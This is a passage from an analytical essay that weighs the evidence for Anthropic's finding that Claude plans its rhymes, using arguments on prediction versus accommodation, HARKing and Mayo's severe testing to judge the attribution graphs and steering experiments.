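To test this beyond a single couplet, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

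If the model improvised its rhymes, there would be no reason to expect this result, because hardly any of these lines would have ended in either word without steering. The test makes it unlikely that the carrot couplet was a fluke. But Lindsey and colleagues don't give the steering strength or the counts behind the 70% figure. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, they probably pooled the results for the two words, which would mean 35 successes in 50 lines. Treating those lines as independent would put the true rate between about 56% and 81%, but the real uncertainty is larger because each poem contributed two lines.

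It is also unclear what counted as a success. The examples of successful injections include a poem that begins "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall,". The line listed for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which doesn't end in "rabbit". The poem may be included because "green" worked, or the researchers may have accepted words with a similar meaning. If they did, the 70% figure rests on a looser criterion than the one they describe. One doubtful case would hardly change the total, but readers can't tell from the paper how many there were.

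The "hare" result also suggests that the injected feature sometimes conveys the idea of a rabbit more than the word. That difference is crucial for planning a rhyme, because "hare" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In the original couplet, the features for rhyme and for the "ab" sound could have helped the model choose "rabbit". The injected "rabbit" feature had no such support in a poem whose first line ended in "fall".

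### The poems without a visible plan

The team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it investigated. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may not have learned features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The first explanation is quite plausible, because the transcoder fails to capture much of what the model computes. But if the second is right, the team's original guess was correct for some poems, and the carrot couplet shows only one of the ways the model writes verse.

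In the 25-poem test, injecting a word at the line break could make most of the poems end with that word, so the route from the line break to the last word seems to be widely available. The test doesn't show that the model puts a word there without intervention, because an injected plan might work even in a poem that the model would otherwise have improvised.

Lindsey and colleagues claim only that planning occurs in the examples they show, though they say it is probably more widespread. They don't say how many poems they looked at, so "about half" could mean five out of ten or fifty out of a hundred. A method that doesn't depend on a transcoder could help to separate the two explanations. Ma and Rui later ran two such tests on open models, decoding the rhyme and swapping activations. Running these tests on the poems in which Lindsey's team found no planned word could show whether information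 about the ending was present at the line break, and whether the model used it.

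## Predicting a result and explaining it afterwards

The Anthropic team formed the planning hypothesis after seeing the graph for "rabbit", and then ran interventions to test it. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence counts for more when a hypothesis predicts it than when the hypothesis was formed to explain it. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes mainly "impress the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute from Whewell and Mill to the present. The dispute affects how strongly the graph and the interventions each support the planning hypothesis.

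### Old evidence, new evidence and unused evidence

*Accommodation* means forming or adjusting a hypothesis so that it fits data already seen. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory made it fit the measurements by proposing that phlogiston has negative weight.

Evidence has *temporal novelty* if nobody knew it when the hypothesis was formed. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev arranged the known chemical elements in a table, found gaps in the pattern, and described the elements that should fill them. A few years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which matched one of those descriptions. Maher (1988) uses this as his main historical example in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*.

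Evidence is *use-novel* if it was not used to construct the hypothesis it supports, regardless of when it was collected. Astronomers had known about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. Philosophers usually think Einstein did not build the theory to fit that shift, so they count the shift as use-novel evidence even though it was already known.

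Elie Zahar used the Mercury example in 1973 but defined novelty slightly differently, calling a fact novel if it wasn't part of the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. Michael Gardner later pointed out that a scientist can leave a fact unused even when it is part of the problem, and he named this second idea use-novelty. John Worrall developed it further. Most philosophers now prefer use-novelty to temporal novelty because, as Dellsén (2025) explains in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, any benefit of prediction should remain if the data already existed but played no part in constructing the hypothesis.

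Outsiders can't easily check use-novelty, because a scientist who knows a result may fit a theory to it without noticing. This is mostly not a problem for the poem study, because the team could not have used the results of interventions it had not yet run.

### Why a successful prediction might count for more

*Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it than when it accommodated it. On the strong version of this view, prediction is better in itself, while on the weak version it is a sign of something else that makes the hypothesis more likely to be true.

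Maher argues for predictivism with an example of two people and a coin. The first person watches 99 tosses, which look random, recites the results and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. The second person writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet most people would put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about a half in the first case and close to one in the second.

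Maher explains this by what the tosses reveal about each person's method. In his simplified version, a method is either completely reliable or no better than random, so that

P(100th toss is as stated) = P(reliable) × 1 + P(random) × ½

Suppose we initially think there is one chance in a billion billion that someone can reliably predict coin tosses. A guesser would get 99 right with probability (½)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. If the person predicts 99 tosses correctly, the odds are therefore around 600 billion to one that they have a reliable method. Reciting the results after the tosses is no evidence of such a method, because anyone can do it.

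The argument depends on several assumptions, and Maher shows that predictivism can fail without them. One is that we are initially unsure whether the method is reliable. Another is that being shown the data isn't itself a clue to the next result. It would be a clue if an experimenter secretly tossed the coin 100 times beforehand and showed people the first 99 results only when the 100th was heads. Accommodation would then be a better sign than prediction that the 100th toss was heads.

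Marc Lange changed the example so that the difference almost disappears. In his version, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people say that the 100th toss will continue the pattern, and we now trust them about equally. Lange concludes that the difference in the original case depended on the sequence looking like an arbitrary list, in which one correct item is no reason to expect the next. Correctly predicting such a list suggests that something ties its items together, but we can see the pattern in an alternating sequence for ourselves.

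Roger White's argument, from 2003, compares a theorist to an archer who may or may not be good at aiming at the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theorist has chosen a theory that fits a certain result. Either she designed it to fit, or she may have chosen it in a way that reliably aims at the truth.
2. If she didn't design it to fit, its success is evidence that her aim is reliable.
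3. If she did design it to fit, the design already explains the success, which is then no evidence about her aim.
4. A theory chosen by someone with a reliable aim is more likely to be true.
5. So, other things being equal, the result supports the theory more if she didn't design the theory to fit it.

White thinks this advantage remains even for someone who knows everything the scientific community knows. Scientists can't fully tell how reliable their own instruments and standards of judgement are, so they can still learn something from a successful prediction.

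Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, start from a danger in accommodation. Real data contain errors, and a hypothesis with enough adjustable parts can fit those errors as well as the underlying pattern. This is *overfitting*, and it makes a hypothesis worse at predicting new data. One way to guard against it is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

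score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. To take made-up figures, a model with two parameters and a log probability of −50 scores −52. A model with eight parameters might fit better, at −47, but it scores only −55, so we should expect it to predict less well.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing everything. If we know little about the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think she didn't overfit. But if both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the theories' scores, it makes no further difference who predicted and who accommodated.

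### The reply that dates make no difference

Critics of predictivism reply that whether evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the content of both, not on when someone thought of the hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason provides additional support, which a lucky guess would lack.

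Colin Howson makes a related point about hypotheses with free parameters. Suppose that two general theories start out equally probable. One implies a result directly, while the other fits it only after a scientist uses the result to set a parameter. The adjusted version is more specific than the general theory it came from, so it was initially no more probable than that theory and possibly much less. It can therefore end up less probable than its rival, even if successful prediction is not treated as extra evidence.

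Howson also showed that accommodated evidence can be very strong. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn a thousand times, putting it back each time, and gets black 300 times. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Dellsén adds that if accommodated evidence counted for nothing, a well-tested hypothesis would lose all its earlier support when scientists revised it to fit one more result.

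Maher accepts that a hypothesis asserts the same thing whenever it is proposed, but he denies that this settles the matter. If we also learn how someone came to propose the hypothesis, that information is part of our total evidence, and it makes a difference in the coin example. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall answers that Maher's analysis gives the order of theory and evidence no scientifically significant role of its own.

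The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most of the defences above treat prediction as evidence of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory without too many adjustable parts. White goes further, but even his argument concerns what we can infer from success about the theorist's aim. This evidence is most useful when we can't examine those things directly, so a reader who can examine the hypothesis, the data and the methods needs it much less.

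### Two laboratories with the same graph

Suppose two laboratories trace the carrot couplet in the same model with the same transcoder and get identical graphs. One had expected the model to plan its rhymes, and the other had expected it to improvise. Both conclude that the model planned.

The graph supports planning equally strongly in both. Its force depends on how much more likely such a graph would be if the model planned than if it improvised, as Bayes' rule shows:

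new odds of planning = old odds × P(graph | planning) / P(graph | improvisation)

Suppose the graph is ten times as likely if the model planned the couplet as if it didn't. The first laboratory started with odds of three to one in favour of planning and now has thirty to one. The second started with one to three and now has about three to one. The graph multiplied the odds by ten in both cases. An outsider who knows about both laboratories has to settle on a single probability, because both sets of odds are about whether the same model planned the same couplet.

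What an outsider learns about the laboratories does differ. The first made a correct prediction, which is a reason to trust its next one a little more. But this is a long way from 99 coin tosses. If we gave the laboratory a 20% chance of being a reliable judge of such questions, and otherwise assumed it was choosing between two options at random, its success would raise that figure only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

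A more detailed prediction would have impressed us more. If the first laboratory had predicted that features for "rabbit" and "habit" would appear at the line break, its success would have been hard to attribute to chance.

Eric Barnes argues that a successful prediction also supports the background beliefs that led to it. Suppose the first laboratory expected planning because it thought that models learn to plan wherever this helps them predict text. Its success would lend some support to that belief, which applies to much more than poems. The second laboratory's failed prediction would count against its reasons for making it. In the real case, the couplet suggests that Batson's analogy with addition is a less dependable guide than he had thought.

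The second laboratory has one advantage, which comes from the possibility of bias. Dellsén argues that scientists who predict a result have a motive to bend the data towards their hypothesis, whether by fraud or by self-deception. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing its effects, though it didn't exist. Scientists can't bend data towards a hypothesis that they haven't thought of yet. Dellsén expresses the effect of doubtful data with a rule due to Richard Jeffrey:

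P_new(H) = P(H | D) × P_new(D) + P(H | not D) × P_new(not D)

For example, suppose a hypothesis is 90% likely if the reported data are accurate and 30% likely if they aren't. The hypothesis is then 87% likely if we are 95% sure the data are accurate, and 81% likely if we are 85% sure.

This matters for attribution graphs because researchers label and group features by hand. A team hoping to find planning might too readily label an ambiguous feature "rabbit", while a team expecting improvisation would have no motive to do so, at least until it noticed the candidate words. The thought experiment removes most of this worry by making the graphs identical, but real readers rarely have a second laboratory's graph for comparison.

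Suppose each laboratory had sealed its expectation in an envelope before computing the graph, and the people labelling the features didn't know what the expectations were. The envelopes would prove that the expectations came first, and keeping them sealed during labelling would prevent the expectations from influencing the labels. Both are real benefits, but neither changes what the graph implies about the model.

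Suppose that a visitor to the second laboratory had left a sealed note saying "planning", which everyone forgot until after the analysis. The note might raise our opinion of the visitor, but it should make us more confident of planning only if the visitor seemed to know something about the model that the laboratory didn't. If prediction were better in itself, the same graph would support the same hypothesis to one degree for the visitor, who predicted it, and to another for the laboratory, which formed it from the graph.

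### Sorting the evidence about the couplet

The Anthropic team was in the same position as the second laboratory. It reported that it had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, and the graph contradicted that expectation. Nobody had derived the graph from the planning hypothesis beforehand, so the result was not a successful prediction of planning.

The graph is therefore accommodated evidence for planning. Lindsey and colleagues then used the hypothesis to predict the results of experiments they had not yet run. This distinction between the graph and the experiments assumes that the paper presents the work in the order it was done.

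| Evidence | Relation to planning |
|---|---|
| Graph for "rabbit" | Accommodated: the team formed the hypothesis from it |
| New endings after steering at the line break | Use-novel: planning implied that the ending would change |
| Weaker "rabbit" and "habit" features after suppressing the "it" rhyme | Of little weight: the method may have produced most of the drop |
| Steering works only at the line break | Use-novel: the first graph showed the candidate words only there |
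| Graph for "like" | Accommodated, as regards the route through features for comparisons |
| "A powerful habit" and the rewritten lines | Use-novel: backward planning implied that earlier words would change |
| Injected words in 25 other poems | Use-novel, for the claim that a word injected at the line break can direct a line |
| Planned-word features in about half of the poems | Accommodated: the claim that the model "often" plans describes what the team found |

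The team is more like Penny than Annie because it formed its hypothesis from one part of the evidence and tested it on another. On Hitchcock and Sober's view, the success of that test is also a reason to trust the team's reading of the first part. If the "rabbit" label had been a misreading of a noisy graph, suppressing that feature would probably not have removed "rabbit" from the end of the line.

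The comparison with Penny isn't perfect, because the team could adjust the steering strength and the choice of layers after seeing what worked. Like free parameters, these choices make it easier for an intervention to produce the expected change. The team predicted the direction of the change, but its size depended partly on tuning, so the 95% for "habit", for instance, shouldn't count as a figure that the planning hypothesis got right.

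Accommodated evidence isn't necessarily weak, as Howson's urn example shows, and the graph for "rabbit" is fairly strong evidence. Worrall's theory of confirmation helps explain which parts of the planning hypothesis the graph supports. His example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Scientists can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands support that wavelength only if there is separate reason to think light is a wave.

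The planning hypothesis similarly leaves open which words the model considers and where it represents them. The team filled in these details from the graph, which shows "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. But the graph also supports the general hypothesis, because there is no obvious way to fill in the details of improvisation that would give the model a path from those early features to the last word. Lange's point about arbitrary lists also helps here, since the planning hypothesis is a simple idea that ties the features together, and one could easily have stated it before seeing them.

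The poems without planned-word features are a harder case. They look like counterexamples to the claim that the model generally plans its rhymes, but the transcoder may have missed some planned words. Karl Popper called an explanation *ad hoc* if scientists introduce it to deal with a particular difficulty and can't test it independently. This explanation isn't ad hoc in his sense, because researchers could test it without a transcoder. But until someone does so for these poems, it adds no support for the general claim.

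Studies of other models provide evidence that could not have shaped the original hypothesis, and their results are mixed. In small open models, Jacopin also found that steering works at one position, but found no plan at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning in the larger models of Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, but no strong backward planning.

### Why it matters that the team reported its failed guess

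After seeing the result, the team could have claimed that it had suspected Claude of planning its rhymes and had computed a graph to find out. Readers would then have taken the graph for a successful prediction. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr gave the name *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to the practice of presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as if it had come first.

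In *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about prediction, Douglas and Magnus consider why it seems wrong for a scientist to pretend she predicted a result she already knew. The natural answer is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. They point out that this makes sense only if predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a known result does, so someone who agrees with Keynes that it doesn't might wonder what the harm is.

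But HARKing does harm even if dates have no importance in themselves, because it hides how much searching led to the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

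1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A researcher who reports one such correlation as the hypothesis she set out to test is like someone who sees the 99 tosses in Maher's example and then claims to have predicted them. Her report makes it look as if she made only one comparison, with a 5% chance of error. It also conceals any hypotheses that failed, so readers think too highly of her judgement.

Lindsey and colleagues reported the hypothesis that failed and made it clear that its replacement came from the graph. Anthropic was equally open in its post for general readers, which gives the poem as its first example of a surprise. They could easily have claimed to have predicted the result. Because they didn't, readers can treat the graph as evidence that the new hypothesis was formed to fit, and look to the interventions for predictions. Readers still can't tell how many other ideas the team tried and dropped.

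Within a few paragraphs, Lindsey and colleagues use "hypothesized" for improvisation and "hypothesis" for planning. When they write that the interventions "confirm our hypothesis", they mean the planning hypothesis, which they formed from the graph. A reader who skips to that sentence could easily conclude that the team had expected planning all along.

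## Whether the experiment could have come out the other way

The predictions about the interventions on the couplet succeeded, but that is poor evidence for planning if they would have succeeded without it. In 1991 the philosopher Deborah Mayo argued that people value use-novel evidence, meaning evidence that wasn't used to construct the hypothesis, because they want hypotheses to face severe tests. Whether the couplet provided a severe test depends on what the team would have seen if Claude had improvised the line.

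### What makes a test severe

Karl Popper held that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute it. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) points out that he didn't mean sincerity as a state of mind. Trying hard to find a flaw is not enough, because the researcher may be using a method that could never find one.

Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, defines severity by what the method can do. A hypothesis H passes a severe test if the result fits H and if the test would very probably have given a worse fit were H false. In symbols:

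severity = P(a worse fit with H than the actual result | H is false)

She compares two exams. The strict exam fails 99% of students who know less than nine-tenths of the material, while the lax one fails only 40% of them. Passing the strict exam is good evidence that a student knows the material, but passing the lax one is not, because 60% of badly prepared students pass it too. In the extreme case, a teacher wants to know whether a student can recite all fifty US state capitals, and passes anyone who can recite anything aloud. A student who passes may well know the capitals, but passing is no evidence that she does.

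On this definition, the team's motives don't matter, so the study could have tested improvisation severely even though Lindsey's team was looking for it and not trying to refute it. Mayo stresses in a blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), that severity belongs to a particular claim, tested in a particular way, with particular data. It therefore makes no sense to ask how severe the poem study was as a whole, because the same experiment can test one claim about the couplet well and another hardly at all.

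### Can a graph show improvisation?

If attribution graphs showed planning in every model, whether or not it planned, the graph for "rabbit" would be no evidence that this model plans its rhymes.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo describes how to rule out a fault of this kind. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales, which all register three extra pounds when she picks up three copies of her one-pound book. After the trip, all three show a gain of four or five pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. She concludes that she has put on about four pounds, because it would be a preposterous coincidence if the scales weighed the books correctly and only her incorrectly.

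Researchers could check whether attribution graphs can reveal improvisation by tracing a model already known to improvise. They could train a small model so that errors on later words never adjust its computation at earlier ones. Training would then do little to encourage preparing rhymes in advance, and researchers could trace how the model writes couplets. Neither of Anthropic's papers describes such a test. But the methods paper contains graphs in which separate paths meet only at the output, so the method can at least produce a different kind of result.

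Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the smaller research model answers "basketball" with a probability of 65%. Ameisen and colleagues found one path from the words "plays" and "sport", which promotes sports in general, and another from the name, which promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the support for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. The team had expected something similar for the couplet, with the rhyme in place of the general category of sports.

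The same model also completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the "N". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own initial, and these paths join in features for writing "DAG". The addition of 36 and 59 is a better comparison in one respect, because it was studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit, and the 8 is what adding 9 to 9 would give. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, which has no such simple explanation. Still, the path for the sum's rough size was clearly separable from the path for its last digit.

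These examples show that a graph can display parallel paths, but not that it can be used to distinguish an improvised line from a planned one. In each example the model is about to give its answer, so there is no text in between during which the model might have been working towards that answer.

A study of another model comes closer. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their two criteria for planning were that a feature directly promotes a future word, and that suppressing the feature early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the future word from the output. No feature met both criteria. The researchers also inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand and found one group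 of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

This is almost exactly the kind of improvisation that Anthropic's team had expected, and the first line was the same. Nainani and colleagues used a related but not identical method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features one layer at a time. Hanna and Ameisen also report an improvisation-like circuit in a Qwen-3 model. So studying a rhyming couplet with tools of this general type doesn't automatically produce evidence of planning.

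### How severely the study tested planning

The graph for "rabbit" by itself was only a moderately severe test, partly because the team did not specify in advance what would count as planning. Mayo illustrates the danger with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around each cluster of holes and passes for a marksman. A candidate word would have looked like planning on the line break or on any of the six words before "rabbit", and having seven places to look gave a misleading feature more chances to turn up. By the time of the interventions, though, the team had already fixed what would count as success, and the results had to meet that standard.

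How much the interventions prove depends on the rival explanation. One possibility is that "rabbit" was present at the line break but Claude never used it. The ending changed when the team suppressed "rabbit", but that result, taken alone, is not a very severe test of this possibility. Suppressing an unused feature should make no difference, but the team pushed this one far below zero. Later steps might ignore an ordinary trace of "rabbit" and still react to a huge signal in the opposite direction.

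The graph partly fills this gap. It traces the feature's influence at normal strength, but only in the replacement model, while the interventions act on Claude itself, but at an abnormal strength. Anyone who thinks the candidate had no effect has to explain why the two methods agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but the team took the features for its interventions from the transcoder that produced the graph, so a fault in the transcoder could affect both.

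Another rival explanation is that a strong injection at the line break will put almost any word at the end of the next line. The test on 25 other poems suggests that this is often true, so a successful injection is weak evidence about Claude's own plans. A natural control would add a random direction of the same size at the line break. If that also turned "rabbit" into "habit", the change would not depend on the feature's meaning. Lindsey and colleagues report no such control for the couplet, and their comparison between tokens only partly substitutes for it.

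Very strong steering can also break a model. In one coding task, when Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for an opening bracket, Gemma produced a stream of "the" and "The". They put such cases in a "can't say" category, because a broken output lacks the future word whether or not the model had planned it. Claude's steered lines were mostly grammatical and often apt, so damage is unlikely to explain them. "A powerful habit" is particularly hard to explain as damage or as a direct effect of steering on the last word, since the words before the ending also changed to fit it.

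The team was free to choose the layers where an intervention worked best, which makes the test slightly less severe. Rubin (2025), following Mayo, explains that such selective choices make a procedure more likely to pass a false hypothesis. But choosing layers is unlikely to produce a well-formed line that leads to the right word.

An experiment can test a claim well without ruling out every alternative theory. In 1919 astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight, and critics have since noted that theories other than Einstein's could predict the same bending. Mayo replies that those theories were not rivals to the claim about how much the light bends, which the measurements tested well. Similarly, the interventions can show what Claude's "rabbit" feature at the line break does without settling why Claude has it. Explanations of how training leads a model to store early information,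 such as pre-caching and breadcrumbs, differ only on the second question.

| Claim | How severely tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A word feature at the line break can decide how Claude's next line ends | Severely | Unclear what counted as success in the other poems |
| Claude's own "rabbit" feature helped to produce "rabbit" in this couplet | Fairly severely | No intervention at normal strength, and no random control |
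| The same feature shaped the words before "rabbit" | Fairly severely | Few printed examples |
| Claude usually plans its rhymes | Barely | No planned word found in about half of the poems |

### What a negative result would have meant

If the graph had shown nothing at the line break, that would not have been enough to conclude that improvisation had passed the test, because a procedure can be a severe test of one conclusion and a weak test of the opposite one. Mayo gives the example of a very sensitive medical scan. It almost never misses a disease, so a clear result is excellent evidence of health, but if it also often raises false alarms, a positive result is poor evidence of disease.

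Attribution graphs have the opposite problem to the scan. They can easily miss a plan, but most of their known faults would not create a false one. The transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or it may have split the word among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", looked for a feature active on all of them, and found none. They also found that features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A planned "rabbit" could likewise be split among several narrow features that nobody would recognise as a plan.

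Error nodes can also hide a plan. In one failed case, the researchers asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. A couplet is much more ordinary text, but a plan inside an error node would be just as invisible. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In discussing safety audits, they warn that failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, and the same caution applies to failing to find a plan.

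The poems themselves give a rough idea of how often the method misses. Let p be the share of poems that Claude really planned, and d the chance that the researchers find the planned word when there is one. They found planned words in about half of the poems. If none of those were false alarms, then

p × d ≈ 0.5, so d ≈ 0.5 / p

If Claude planned every poem, the method detected only half of the plans. If Claude planned 80% of the poems, the method detected about 63% of the plans. The other 20% of poems were improvised, and they make up only 40% of the poems in which the method found no plan. In either case, finding no plan at the line break would usually have meant that the method had missed one.

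If the only evidence for improvisation were a line break where the method found no plan, d would also be the severity of the test that improvisation had passed. At 63%, that severity falls between those of Mayo's lax and strict exams, much closer to the lax one. The method could be perfect only if Claude improvised exactly the half of the poems in which it found no plan, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

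The team could have found stronger evidence of improvisation than the absence of a detectable plan at the line break. A graph would have been positive evidence if it had shown clear paths for sense and rhyme that met at "rabbit" and accounted for nearly all of its support. The researchers could then have altered the activations at the line break and found no change in the ending. Ma and Rui's swapping test would suit this, because it needs no transcoder. Improvisation could therefore have passed a severe test, but showing this would have taken considerably more work than refuting it did.

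### Which assumption failed?

The early "rabbit" contradicted the team's prediction, but the prediction didn't follow from improvisation alone. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued at the start of the twentieth century that an experiment in physics can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, counts this among Duhem's most important contributions. If improvisation (I) predicts a result only with the help of auxiliary assumptions (A₁, A₂ and so on), a failed prediction shows that

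not (I and A₁ and A₂ and …)

and logic alone doesn't say which of them is false.

Duhem's problem arises even in famous experiments. In the nineteenth century, physicists compared the speed of light in air and water to find out whether light consists of particles or waves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, they saw a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one, and they needed other assumptions to infer anything about speed from the spots. Similarly, the Anthropic team saw numbers at a line break. To read them as a planned "rabbit", they had to assume that the label was right, that the replacement model worked like Claude on this prompt, and that they missed nothing important by freezing the attention patterns.

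Probability gives one way to divide the blame. To take made-up figures, suppose we think improvisation 70% likely and the tools 90% likely to be reliable. Reliable tools never show an early candidate in an improvised line, but they show one in half of planned lines. Unreliable tools show one in 20% of lines of either kind. If we see an early candidate, the probability of improvisation becomes

(0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 9%

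while our confidence in the tools falls only from 90% to 87%. Improvisation takes nearly all the blame, because we trusted the tools more to begin with. Had we given the tools an even chance of being reliable, and expected unreliable ones to show a false candidate half the time, improvisation would still stand at 54%.

Mayo avoids calculations like this, because the starting probabilities are usually a matter of personal choice. She prefers to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. Gregory Wheeler objects that this sets a very high standard, because every auxiliary assumption must pass a severe test before she can blame the hypothesis. He doubts that this can be done. Imre Lakatos, whom Mayo discusses, had a related worry that scientists have to decide at some point that no outside factor is to blame, and that this decision is risky.

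Some of the auxiliary assumptions did get a reasonable test in the couplet. The steering results support the "rabbit" label. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence between features in their graphs with the effects of suppressing features in the real model. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that they put the effects in the same order. The graphs are therefore a useful guide, but not every arrow in them can be trusted. The assumption about attention has weaker support. A graph can't explain why information from the line break reached the last word, but the interventions show that a change at the line break affected that word.

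Wheeler's standard is probably too strict here, because not every faulty assumption would support the claim that Claude improvises. A missing feature or a large error node can hide a candidate word but can't easily create one. To defend improvisation, someone would need a fault that produces a false "rabbit" at the line break, gives it arrows to the last word, and makes Claude's ending change under steering. Planning would have been much easier to defend if the graph had shown no candidate word, because the missing-feature explanation was already available.

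### Lines that are partly planned

Even if improvisation is the hypothesis at fault, that doesn't establish planning. It's easy to assume it does when only two hypotheses are under discussion. Mayo's blog post criticises the suggestion that a single white swan could severely test the claim that 90% of swans are white, provided the only alternative is that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the alternative, but it doesn't show that 90% of swans are white. Similarly, an early "rabbit" with some effect on the ending refutes pure improvisation, but it doesn't show that Claude chose the whole line to reach that word.

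A mixture of early planning and late rhyming is quite plausible. Claude's graphs usually show several mechanisms working in parallel, and a candidate word at the line break could be one of several influences on the last word. Features for the rhyme and for the "ab" sound might also contribute late in the line. A useful experiment would suppress the rhyme features only at the last word and leave the line break alone. If Claude still wrote "rabbit", the early candidate would be enough by itself. If Claude instead wrote a word that fits the sentence but doesn't rhyme, it would be relying on late rhyming as well.

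Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma switches strategy even between similar tasks. They ran their procedure on 60 short programming problems that the model could solve and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fell into neither group. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a single program.

The 13 planning cases also call for some caution. In one, the model writes a formula containing (n+2), and the researchers trace the plan for the "2" back to the first layer at the word "find" in the problem statement, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Suppressing a feature there made the model write a different, incorrect program. This meets the criteria for planning, but the suppression may have changed the program by disturbing how the model understood the task. The criteria may therefore be too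 easy to meet.

Claude could also have settled on a rhyme partway through the line. For this couplet, the evidence is against a purely mid-line choice, because the "rabbit" features were active at the line break and steering worked only there, though other poems may differ. A model might also start with several candidates and drop most of them as the line goes on. "Rabbit" would then be one possibility at the line break and the only sensible one by "starving". To detect this, researchers would have to measure at every word how much the ending still depends on each candidate, at strengths close to those that occur naturally.

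## What the researchers' surprise adds as evidence

Researchers' reactions to a result don't change how severely their experiment tested the claim. Yet most accounts of the couplet emphasize the team's surprise. "The planning thing in poems blew me away," Batson said. That surprise could be an extra reason to believe the finding, since the researchers evidently weren't just confirming what they already thought. It could also be a reason for doubt, since claims that astonish experts often turn out to be wrong. Both arguments have merit, but they use "surprise" in different senses.

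### Three meanings of surprise

In everyday use, surprise is a feeling. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes it as an emotion that arises when what a person observes doesn't match what they expected. Novelty requires only that the person hasn't met the thing before. By that standard, Batson was surprised, because he had bet on improvisation. Ameisen, who "had no idea" that the model was planning, may mostly have experienced novelty. Either way, the feeling is a fact about the researcher, and it bears on Claude only if it reveals something about what the researcher believed or how the team reached its result.

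A result can also be surprising in the sense that it was improbable beforehand, but this alone means little. Itti and Baldi point out in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* that data can be very improbable under each of two hypotheses and so give no reason to prefer either. If Claude had ended the couplet with "crab, it" without any steering, that would have been improbable whether it planned or improvised, so nobody could have concluded much from it. Their example is a stream of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps producing new patterns but soon stops surprising viewers.

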